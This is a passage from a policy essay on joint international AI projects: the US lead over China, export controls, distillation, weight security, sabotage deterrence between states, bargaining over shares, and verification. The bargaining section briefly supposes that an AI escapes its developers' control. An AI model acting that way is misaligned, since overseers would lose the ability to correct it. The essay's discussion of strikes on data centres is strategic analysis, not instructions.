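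The evidence on such threats is discouraging. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj points out that ASML has so far given Europe almost no leverage. The United States has instead put more pressure on Europe because of ASML, and can retaliate over defence, finance or trade. Leicht thinks a threat from a whole coalition, aimed partly at Nvidia, would work better, but nobody has tried one.

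The project would also depend on the United States for coding agents, at least at first. AI agents already write much of the code at the leading companies, and Leicht notes that Anthropic limits the use of its best models to build competing ones. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if everything went well.

Leicht sees much less value in second place than Abecassis and colleagues do. If the United States shares its best models, he argues, middle powers can import them more cheaply than they can build their own. If it withholds them, a follower can't see what to copy, and a weaker model won't protect its owner.

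The June cut-off fits neither case exactly, because it lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A weaker domestic model would have added little then. It would be far more useful if the United States cut off access to every model, because hospitals and tax offices would still need one, even if it was a year out of date.

Leicht does not expect governments to try any of this. For now, he would prefer that they make themselves useful to American developers, for example by hosting data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to models.

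### What governments have agreed to so far

In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding for Scientist AI, which Bengio's Montreal organisation LawZero is developing. This was the closest two governments came to joint development that year. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, or a little over C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The combined sum is less than xAI spent to train Grok 4, and less than a thousandth of Leicht's $500 billion.

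The two governments are also funding something different from a frontier project. LawZero wants Scientist AI to speed up research and help people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Leicht considers LawZero's search for a new kind of AI a long shot, and thinks that if it found one, a company with more chips would probably have found it too. But if LawZero finds an easier way to supervise agents, both leaders could adopt it and be more careful without losing as much time.

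Other governments have called for oversight but have not offered to build anything together. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a statement endorsed by 20 countries and the European Union. According to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in the Indian Express, the statement asks developers to test systems before release and give independent evaluators access, and asks governments to agree on common safety standards and explore a new international institution. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India.

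Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also called in September for a world body to oversee the AI industry. Such a body could slow the race if the United States and China accepted its authority. Without them, it would supervise only countries that are not close to building superintelligence.

### When a third project would add to the race

A coalition that stayed years behind the United States and China would not alarm either country. It would become a competitor once it was close enough to overtake one of them if that country paused. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, an extra competitor raises the risk of disaster.

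The coalition could also speed up the race without being a serious contender. Leicht wants it to hire researchers from American companies, partly because they would bring unpublished techniques. That would shorten the American lead over the coalition, and over China as well if the coalition published its methods or guarded them badly.

In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht considers a follower that stays four months behind the Americans and publishes its models. The United States would then have four months to prepare its defences against each new capability before terrorists and hostile states had it too. American companies would have the same four months to make money from each model, so both they and the government would be in more of a hurry. But losing the race would be less frightening if everyone caught up within four months, so some of the pressure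 might disappear.

China's reaction would depend on whose side it thought the coalition was on. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 that it should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the best, according to Broadband Breakfast. Since China is now second, that would mean overtaking it. Macron said at the same summit that democracies want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. If the coalition adopted these aims, China would probably see it as a second American-aligned project, even if its members considered it independent, and might speed up its own AI development.

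The coalition could lower these risks by keeping its model weights secret, offering the United States and China the same terms, and promising not to overtake either country if it paused for safety. But that last promise would be hard to reconcile with Leicht's plan, in which only a frontier model is worth the money.

### When it would restrain the leaders

A coalition could also use its strength to ask for a seat in a wider project, or to ask the United States and China to slow down. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a seat is easier to get. Britain regained American cooperation by building its own bomb, but this did nothing to end the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

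Guywj would have middle powers bargain first and build a model only if that failed. They would pool the parts of the supply chain they control, including ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use them to demand access to American models. Bargaining would cost far less than $500 billion, and it would test, before the members spent that money, whether they could stay together if the United States tried to buy them off one by one.

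Access alone would do nothing to slow the race. The post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests a more ambitious demand, that any superintelligence the United States or China builds should refuse to help its owner disempower the middle powers. That would make defeat less dangerous for countries that aren't racing. For it to work, the middle powers would need a way to check how the finished system had been trained, and they would have to secure agreement to the demand while they still had bargaining power.

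To make the United States and China slow down, the coalition would need leverage over both. The threats that Leicht and guywj discuss target the United States. They would hurt China less, because export controls already stop it from buying ASML's most advanced machines. If only the United States slowed down, China would catch up, so American leaders would have a good reason to refuse.

The coalition's own market might be more useful. Leicht thinks it would be the largest in the world, and both American and Chinese companies want to sell there. Members could, for example, buy only from developers that had accepted independent inspections. That rule would be hard to enforce without an alternative supplier, so having a decent model of their own, even if it was not the best, would make their threat to refuse other models more believable.

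It would also be hard to use the same leverage twice. Leicht admits that the coercion shield would use the coalition's strongest assets to protect its project. A coalition that had threatened to stop selling chipmaking machines unless it got chips would struggle to make the same threat again to get a slowdown. During its first two years, the coalition would also depend on the United States for chips and perhaps for coding agents, so it would be in a poor position to make demands.

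If the United States and China agreed to talk about slowing down, they would probably want the coalition to stop as well. Governments that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to end their dependence on the United States might refuse.

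## How large a lead over the outsider is and how it could be kept

A joint project could stay careful despite an outsider if it were far enough ahead. With a two-year lead, it could spend a year testing a system and still finish first. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a version of this argument in September 2026. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that any slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

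Qian asked people in Washington who shared this view how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian suspects that their real answer is "the larger, the better", in which case no lead would be large enough to use. A bloc could guard against this by deciding in advance how many months of its lead to spend on safety, but it would first need to know how long its lead was.

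Nearly all the evidence is about the United States' lead over China. It is also a fair guide to the lead an American-led bloc would have, because the other members would add little to what American companies can already do.

### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding an older American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own tests made it look only two months behind.

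CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with a capability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results and converts the capabilities into a score on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore have a chance of about 93%.

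DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics and science tests. It did much worse on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, scoring 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a hacking test, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But other researchers cannot repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private.

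Epoch AI compares the two countries over a longer period, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A bloc that planned a six-month pause because its average lead was seven months could have a lead of only four months when the pause began.

Much of the other evidence compares open models with closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this is an imperfect substitute for comparing countries because American companies also publish some models and Chinese companies keep some private. Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the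 lag grew to six months.

On a third reading of the same data, open models were about seven months behind, because the average gap was 8 points and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

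The gap in hacking ability between open models and the frontier seemed to narrow in the first half of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

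AISI gives network tests less weight than short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model can also fail a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it is skilled at each step. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. They also don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

Later tests suggested that a large gap remained at the top. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models exploited an average of 20 well enough to run any code they chose,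 and Kimi K3 exploited none. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in hacking.

A model six months behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Some analysts think the US lead over China has almost gone. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's *AI Index* called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated the lead at a similar 3%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4.

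These percentages are differences between scores, which are hard to convert into months. On a test where most good models score near the maximum, even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in scores. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both got 96% on one mathematics competition, although GPT-5.5 was far ahead overall. Lea's figures do suggest that Chinese models are close enough for many everyday uses, which matters more for trade than for the race to superintelligence.

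All these estimates leave out unreleased models. For models that outsiders can test, six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November and expected export controls and a crackdown on copying to hold Chinese developers back.

### How quickly a lead can wear away

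A simple calculation gives an idea of how long more chips can keep a country ahead. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, neither gets any more, and better algorithms make training r times more efficient each year. The follower can match the leader's present model once better algorithms have made up for its missing chips. That takes t years, where r^t = R, or

t = ln R / ln r.

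In the October 2025 count of known clusters, the United States had 4.7 times as much compute as China. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, China could match today's American models in about ten months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio much higher, at about 16 to 1, so the table includes both ratios.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to match today's leader at 4.7 to 1 | Share of that time used by a three-month pause | Time to match today's leader at 16 to 1 |
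|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 17 months | 18% | 30 months |
| 6 times | 10 months | 29% | 19 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 45% | 12 months |

The three rates are assumptions, but other evidence offers a rough check on them. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to researchers, China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone. With a ratio of 16 to 1, that implies a yearly improvement of about 13 times. Part of this improvement could come from added compute. If both countries quadrupled their compute every year, a threefold gain from algorithms would give a combined improvement of 12 times and nearly the same lag. The bottom row of the table is therefore less extreme than it looks, because it can also describe a world in which both sides keep adding chips.

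The calculation assumes that a model's ability depends only on compute and algorithms, and that both countries use the same share of their chips for training. It also assumes that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does. The follower would take longer to catch up if the leader could keep its methods secret, and less time if it could copy the leader's models.

A three-month pause would use up only a small part of the lead in the top row of the table. It would use up almost half of the lead in the bottom row, and a second pause would use up nearly all the rest. One such pause would use up 43% of a measured lead of seven months and 75% of a lead of four months.

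The leader might not lose its lead permanently. If it stopped training new models but kept studying better methods, it could use those methods when it resumed. It would still have more chips, so it could regain much of its lead once it had trained a new model. It would lose more of its lead if the pause also stopped research that it had to do step by step, and less if the outsider made most of its progress by copying the leader, because the outsider would have nothing new to copy.

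If a bloc pauses and expects to recover its lead later, that expectation would help little if the outsider is about to build superintelligence. The bloc would therefore be safer taking a long pause early, while the outsider still has several steps to go, than saving its whole lead for the end. However, the most dangerous systems, and probably the most useful ones to test, would come last.

### Larger training runs

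A joint project could lengthen its lead by pooling chips for larger training runs, as MacAskill proposes. In the simple calculation, tripling the leader's compute would add 5 to 12 months to the time the outsider needs to catch up, and a tenfold increase would add 10 to 25 months. The gain is smaller if algorithms improve faster.

Allies would provide very little of this extra compute. Adding the other six G7 members to the United States would raise the October 2025 ratio from 4.7:1 to 5:1, which is worth less than a month at any of the three rates. Their money could buy more chips, and their suppliers and researchers might help in other ways, but an American-led bloc would get a much larger run mainly by combining American companies' chips.

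If five American companies had equal amounts of compute, a project that merged their compute could run a training job five times larger than any of them could alone. That would put the project seven to 18 months ahead of where a single company would be. But China could respond by merging its own companies' chips. If it also got a fivefold increase, the ratio between the two countries' largest training runs would be the same as before, and both would have more powerful AI sooner.

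Nobody has tried a merger like this, so there is no direct evidence that it would produce the expected lead. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and a government that took those chips for training would lose the income they bring in.

A large pooled project might also invite an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories if it thought this would remove the American lead without starting an all-out war. With American compute at 4.7 times China's, a rival would have to destroy almost four-fifths of it to bring it down to China's level. But if the joint project had put its best chips and staff in a few huge sites, destroying those might be enough.

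A bloc could reduce this risk by spreading its data centres across several member countries, as MacAskill proposes for other reasons. An attacker would then have to strike more targets and risk war with more governments. But training one model across distant sites would require fast connections between them, which a rival could also attack.

### Chip export controls

Export controls widen the lead by slowing the outsider. The United States and its allies control several things that China needs to make advanced chips. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 the United States has banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling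 or slower substitutes.

80,000 Hours says that the United States now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls. But it has only 16 times as much to use, because Chinese companies get a lot of their computing power from American chips. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that these chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

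Chinese companies get some of the chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its best chips, although the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's chip industry. That year, Chinese companies also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules. People normally use these cards for gaming and design, but the cards can also run AI.

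Smugglers also supply China with chips, and in one case they replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting is the largest channel. According to 80,000 Hours, the rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but have not stopped those companies from renting them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home. By late November 2026 the United States was tightening its rules on renting, according to Ahmed,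 but it is too early to tell how much this will help.

A ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would work faster than a ban on selling them. A data centre in Malaysia can stop serving a Chinese customer the same day, whereas a chip already in China will keep working for years. If China lost two-thirds of its compute, the leader's compute advantage would triple and China would need five to 12 more months to catch up. No export rule could achieve such a loss quickly, because many of the American chips are already in China, but a bloc could slow the growth of China's supply.

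It is hard to prove how much the controls have helped so far. In The Business Times, Lea says that DeepSeek's progress casts doubt on whether the United States can stay ahead, and the article adds that it raises questions about how useful the controls are. But we would also expect a narrower gap if the controls were slowing China while copying sped it up. The observed lag is about six and a half months, half of what 80,000 Hours says China's shortage of compute would predict.

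Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that these sales would benefit his company. Still, a bloc could later threaten to cut off a dependent customer, and it would lose that option if controls pushed China to build everything itself. The threat would be most useful if the bloc could carry it out quickly, which is another reason to rent chips rather than sell them.

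Strict controls could also make China more willing to take risks. If it thought the bloc was trying to keep it permanently weak, it might put more money into its own programme and refuse to discuss safety. Conflict over Taiwan is a particular danger because of the island's chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A Chinese government that could not buy Taiwan's chips would lose less if the fighting destroyed the factories.

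### Shutting the outsider out of AI trade

Besides restricting chips, a bloc could, as MacAskill proposes, refuse to buy AI from the outsider or sell it AI services. The outsider's companies would then earn less abroad and have less money for research and chips.

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Lea thinks the whole Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, partly because of a price war at home. Losing foreign customers could therefore hurt these companies, but the Chinese government could pay for frontier research itself if it thought the country's safety depended on it.

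A trade ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download an open model for free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also found that no American open model can compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

The savings from Chinese models can be large. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A bloc that banned DeepSeek would be asking its members' businesses to give up savings like these, and some might ignore the ban.

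The House committee's chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. This suggests that a bloc would need to ban Chinese AI early or offer an affordable alternative, and preferably both.

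The committee recommends building an American alternative. But if a joint project published a good open model, China could download it too, which would conflict with keeping a lead. The project could instead publish models about as good as China's own and keep better ones private. Its members would then have an alternative, and China would learn less from the published models.

Shutting China out of trade would leave it with little to lose if relations got worse. A country that earns money from the bloc's customers and uses the bloc's services has a reason to avoid a confrontation. If the bloc cuts these ties before it has any agreement on superintelligence, it will have fewer penalties left to threaten.

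### Protecting the weights and preventing copying

No lead in compute would help much if the outsider could steal the finished model. An outsider with a fifth of the leader's chips could run roughly a fifth as many copies, which would still be a big advantage if the model could do AI research.

People can easily move large amounts of data without using a network, as the suitcases that went to Malaysia show. Strong security for a frontier model therefore has to cover staff, visitors and equipment as well as hacking. A multinational project would have more staff, visitors and equipment than a single company. It might also have to clear researchers from nine or more countries, each with its own rules on secrets.

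Methods are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can remember an idea and take it to another job, but protecting them could lengthen the lead. Suppose the leader's algorithms become six times more efficient each year. If China gets every improvement, it can match today's American models in ten months at a ratio of 4.7 to 1. If secrecy limits China to its own improvements, and these are only threefold a year, China needs 17 months. To keep its methods secret, the bloc would have to stop publishing much of its research, including some safety research that might have made the outsider's systems safer.

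China can also copy a model without stealing anything. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities distilled from American models.

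The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models, and that this is worth four times as many chips. These two figures are consistent if China has a sixteenth of America's compute. Making that compute count for four times as much cuts the effective ratio from 16:1 to 4:1, which halves the lag in the simple calculation because sixteen is four squared.

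If that estimate is right, preventing distillation could double the American lead from about six and a half months to 13, and would cost much less than making training runs ten times larger. The estimate is uncertain, though, and Chinese developers would look for other ways to improve if they could no longer copy American models.

A joint project could prevent most distillation by keeping its best models from the public. Ordinary companies can't easily do this because they need the income. But MacAskill's plan would offer the project's models to countries in good standing, and any user could try to distill them. The project could limit how many questions each user asked, hide the model's reasoning and share information about suspicious accounts. A determined state could still spread its questions across thousands of accounts in other countries.

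Secrecy can also alarm the outsider. If a bloc releases nothing for a year, China cannot tell whether the bloc has paused for safety or is close to superintelligence. Good protection against theft makes this worse, because spies also tell governments how far a rival has got. A bloc that wanted to protect its methods without alarming outsiders would have to tell them something about its progress.

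### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If the bloc could not stay ahead by building faster or restricting trade, it could threaten to disable the outsider's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can use such threats to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. A state might start by hacking a rival's training run, and bomb its data centres if hacking failed.

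An American-led bloc and China could each threaten the other's data centres. If both threats were believable, neither side could safely finish a superintelligence, and the bloc's lead would be of little use. Such deterrence is therefore better suited to preventing anyone from winning than to helping a joint project win slowly.

Critics doubt that the threats would be believable or effective. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Abecassis behind the Oxford blueprint) examines how the plan would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have studied the risks of preventive attack for RAND.

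Drawing on this work, Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. States could bomb data centres instead, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless, as most AI work does from outside. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is clear evidence of it.

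Even a successful attack might only delay China. In the simple calculation, destroying half of China's compute would add about eight months to its catch-up time if algorithms improved threefold each year, and only three months if they improved sixteenfold. The bloc would have taken a serious risk of war to gain perhaps one or two safety pauses. China would also keep its researchers and any copies of its model weights it had stored elsewhere.

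The threat might be more believable in a severe crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, because the victim would also want to avoid nuclear war.

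These replies make deterrence more plausible, but they also make an accidental war more likely. An attacker would have to act after becoming convinced the danger was real but before the rival had finished, and it might have only a few months. Its information would be poor, since AI systems are hard to count and estimates of their abilities are often wrong. It could attack a project that was years from superintelligence or wait too long to stop one that was close.

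Hacking could make a crisis worse even without any bombing. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. A state might also blame sabotage for an accidental training failure and retaliate against an innocent country.

How a bloc describes its aims could affect the risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear an American project. Both countries would have less reason to attack a bloc that was visibly using its lead to test its systems. But inspectors who could confirm the testing might also learn where the data centres were most vulnerable.

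## What it would take to bring in the last major power

If a bloc could neither outpace China nor hold it back for long, it could try to bring China into the joint project. China would have to prefer a share of that project to a programme of its own, and each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped racing. The United States could also be the country that refuses, and its absence would matter even more than China's.

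### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A country that has not yet committed itself to a race should be easier to recruit, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to have done so. They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from American sources. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if officials fear China.

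Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap that ends with AI systems that improve themselves and surpass people. The roadmap was partly an advertisement, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. The company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, or an eighth of the average that the five big American companies expect to spend in 2026.

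Two published plans from the Chinese state set ambitious goals for AI, but neither makes superintelligence the overriding goal. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and sets a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Ordinary uses of AI can pay for frontier research, so a country could pursue both.

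China's chip purchases suggest that Beijing does not expect superintelligence to arrive within two years and decide everything. A government that did would probably buy every good chip on offer. But in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were probably many years behind. Beijing seems to care more about making its own chips, though the smuggling and the renting abroad suggest that Chinese developers want far more compute than this policy gives them.

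None of this evidence would reveal a secret programme. Most likely, China is competing hard in AI but has not staked its security on reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. An invitation would therefore probably work better before an American-led bloc starts building.

China has also proposed its own institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China presented it as a body that would coordinate rules and help poorer countries get AI, and it would not build superintelligence. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China has a veto in the UN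 Security Council but would have no comparable power in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI.

### Why a rival might accept a share

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins. Until then nobody knows who will win, so every country has a reason to insure itself against losing.

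Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning a race that gives the winner all the gains from superintelligence and the loser nothing. On average, it would get a fifth of the gains, the same as with a guaranteed 20% share. But the first new hospitals and power stations matter more to a country than the last ones, so a government should value half the gains more than half as much as all of them.

A common way to express this is to value a share at its square root. The guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, which is more than twice the gamble's value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. In general, a country whose chance of winning is p should accept any share larger than p².

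| Front-runner's chance of winning | Smallest share the front-runner would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

When each country has an even chance of winning, giving both the smallest share they would accept leaves half the gains to divide, so many deals are possible. Once the front-runner is 95% sure of winning, it would accept no less than 90% of the gains. The rival would then accept almost any share, but the front-runner has little reason to offer it much.

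Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait while the United States did this without starting a preventive war. They also note that the current US administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

Overconfidence can rule out a deal. If the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 50%, they will demand shares of 81% and 25%, which add up to more than 100%. Two governments that hide their best systems from each other could easily both be too optimistic.

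Fear of losing control makes a deal easier. Suppose both governments believe that the winner of a race would have a 15% chance of losing control of its AI (the figure Roussel and colleagues use) and that a joint project would avoid this danger. The same two overconfident countries would then settle for 59% and 18% of the gains, which leaves almost a quarter to bargain over. Good evidence about the danger could therefore help a deal as much as a more generous offer would.

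Valuing a share by its square root suits money better than power. A government might think half the control over superintelligence is worth much less than half as much as full control, because its partner could still betray it. If half the control were worth only a quarter as much as all of it, two equal rivals would each demand 71% of the control to join, so both would rather race. A joint project would have to compensate each major member and also protect it from the other.

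China might also find the shares now on offer too small. Under the square-root rule, China should accept the 0.9% of equity that MacAskill's plan gives for good standing only if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 9.5%.

### The terms of a deal

China would want the power to block decisions that could threaten it, such as deploying a system with military uses. The members could require both the United States and China to agree before the project trained or deployed a more capable system. If they disagreed, the project could not advance, which is safe only if nobody else is racing. The veto should not cover inspections and penalties, because a member that broke the rules could use it to protect itself. The Americans and Soviets disagreed over this issue when they negotiated the Baruch Plan.

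Choosing sites is difficult because a host government could seize the data centres on its soil. If the United States and China each hosted half, each would have something to lose, but each could also race with its half if the partnership collapsed. A neutral host such as Singapore would avoid this, although it could not defend the site against either of them. Current American policy would make it hard to spread the sites across countries. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country.

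China would probably ask the United States to lift its export controls. Trump said at the same briefing that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none. American officials would also worry that China could take the chips and leave the project. Chinese researchers could instead use shared machines at monitored sites, but China would then depend on the project for compute and have good reason to keep its own chip factories running.

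Taiwan makes the chips that the project would need, but Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated the island as a state. MacAskill's suggestion of "Chinese Taipei" addresses what to call Taiwan, but Beijing could still ask for more, such as an end to American arms sales. Trump has called those sales "a very good negotiating chip", and the Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion.

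If the United States sacrificed Taiwan's security to get China to join, it would put the project's chip supply at risk. Japan and South Korea might also wonder what else it would give up. An agreement that covered the output of Taiwan's factories without addressing the island's status would be safer, though it might not be enough to persuade Beijing to join.

Members would be more likely to trust benefits that arrived early. A promise of a large share after superintelligence is worth little if the strongest member no longer needs the others by then. The project could pay out licence income by a fixed formula from its first year and give all members access to each new model on the same day. Even so, early payments would not guarantee that a country received the last and biggest one.

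### If the United States stayed out

If every other country, including China, pooled all its AI compute in a joint project, the project would still start with less than half as much as the United States has. As the front-runner, the United States would also have the least to gain from a deal. On the figures in the table, an American government that was 95% sure of winning the race would want nine-tenths of the gains.

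Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A later president might disagree, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Britain's experience in 1946 might also lead other governments to ask for safeguards that an American president would find hard to grant.

Fear might persuade the United States to join where rewards would not. If the same confident front-runner believed that a race carried a 15% risk of losing control and that a joint project would avoid that risk, it would accept 65% instead of 90%. KJZZ notes that Trump was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, when he announced his intention to agree AI guardrails with China. But a serious accident could lead an American government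 to tighten its controls on everyone else's AI while keeping its own.

### How members could check one another

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what governments would have to monitor to restrain AI development through a worldwide limit on training. A joint project that claimed a monopoly would need most of the same checks on everything its members did outside the project.

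| What inspectors would check | Main tools | How far the tools would work now |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that members already own | Declarations, sales records, satellite images and visits | Fairly well for large data centres, badly for smuggled chips |
| New chips | Inspectors at factories who follow each chip to an approved site | Fairly well, while few factories make them |
| Training runs | Devices that monitor what the chips are doing | Rivals might not trust them |
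| Hidden sites and secret research | Spies, visits to military bases and interviews with researchers | Badly |

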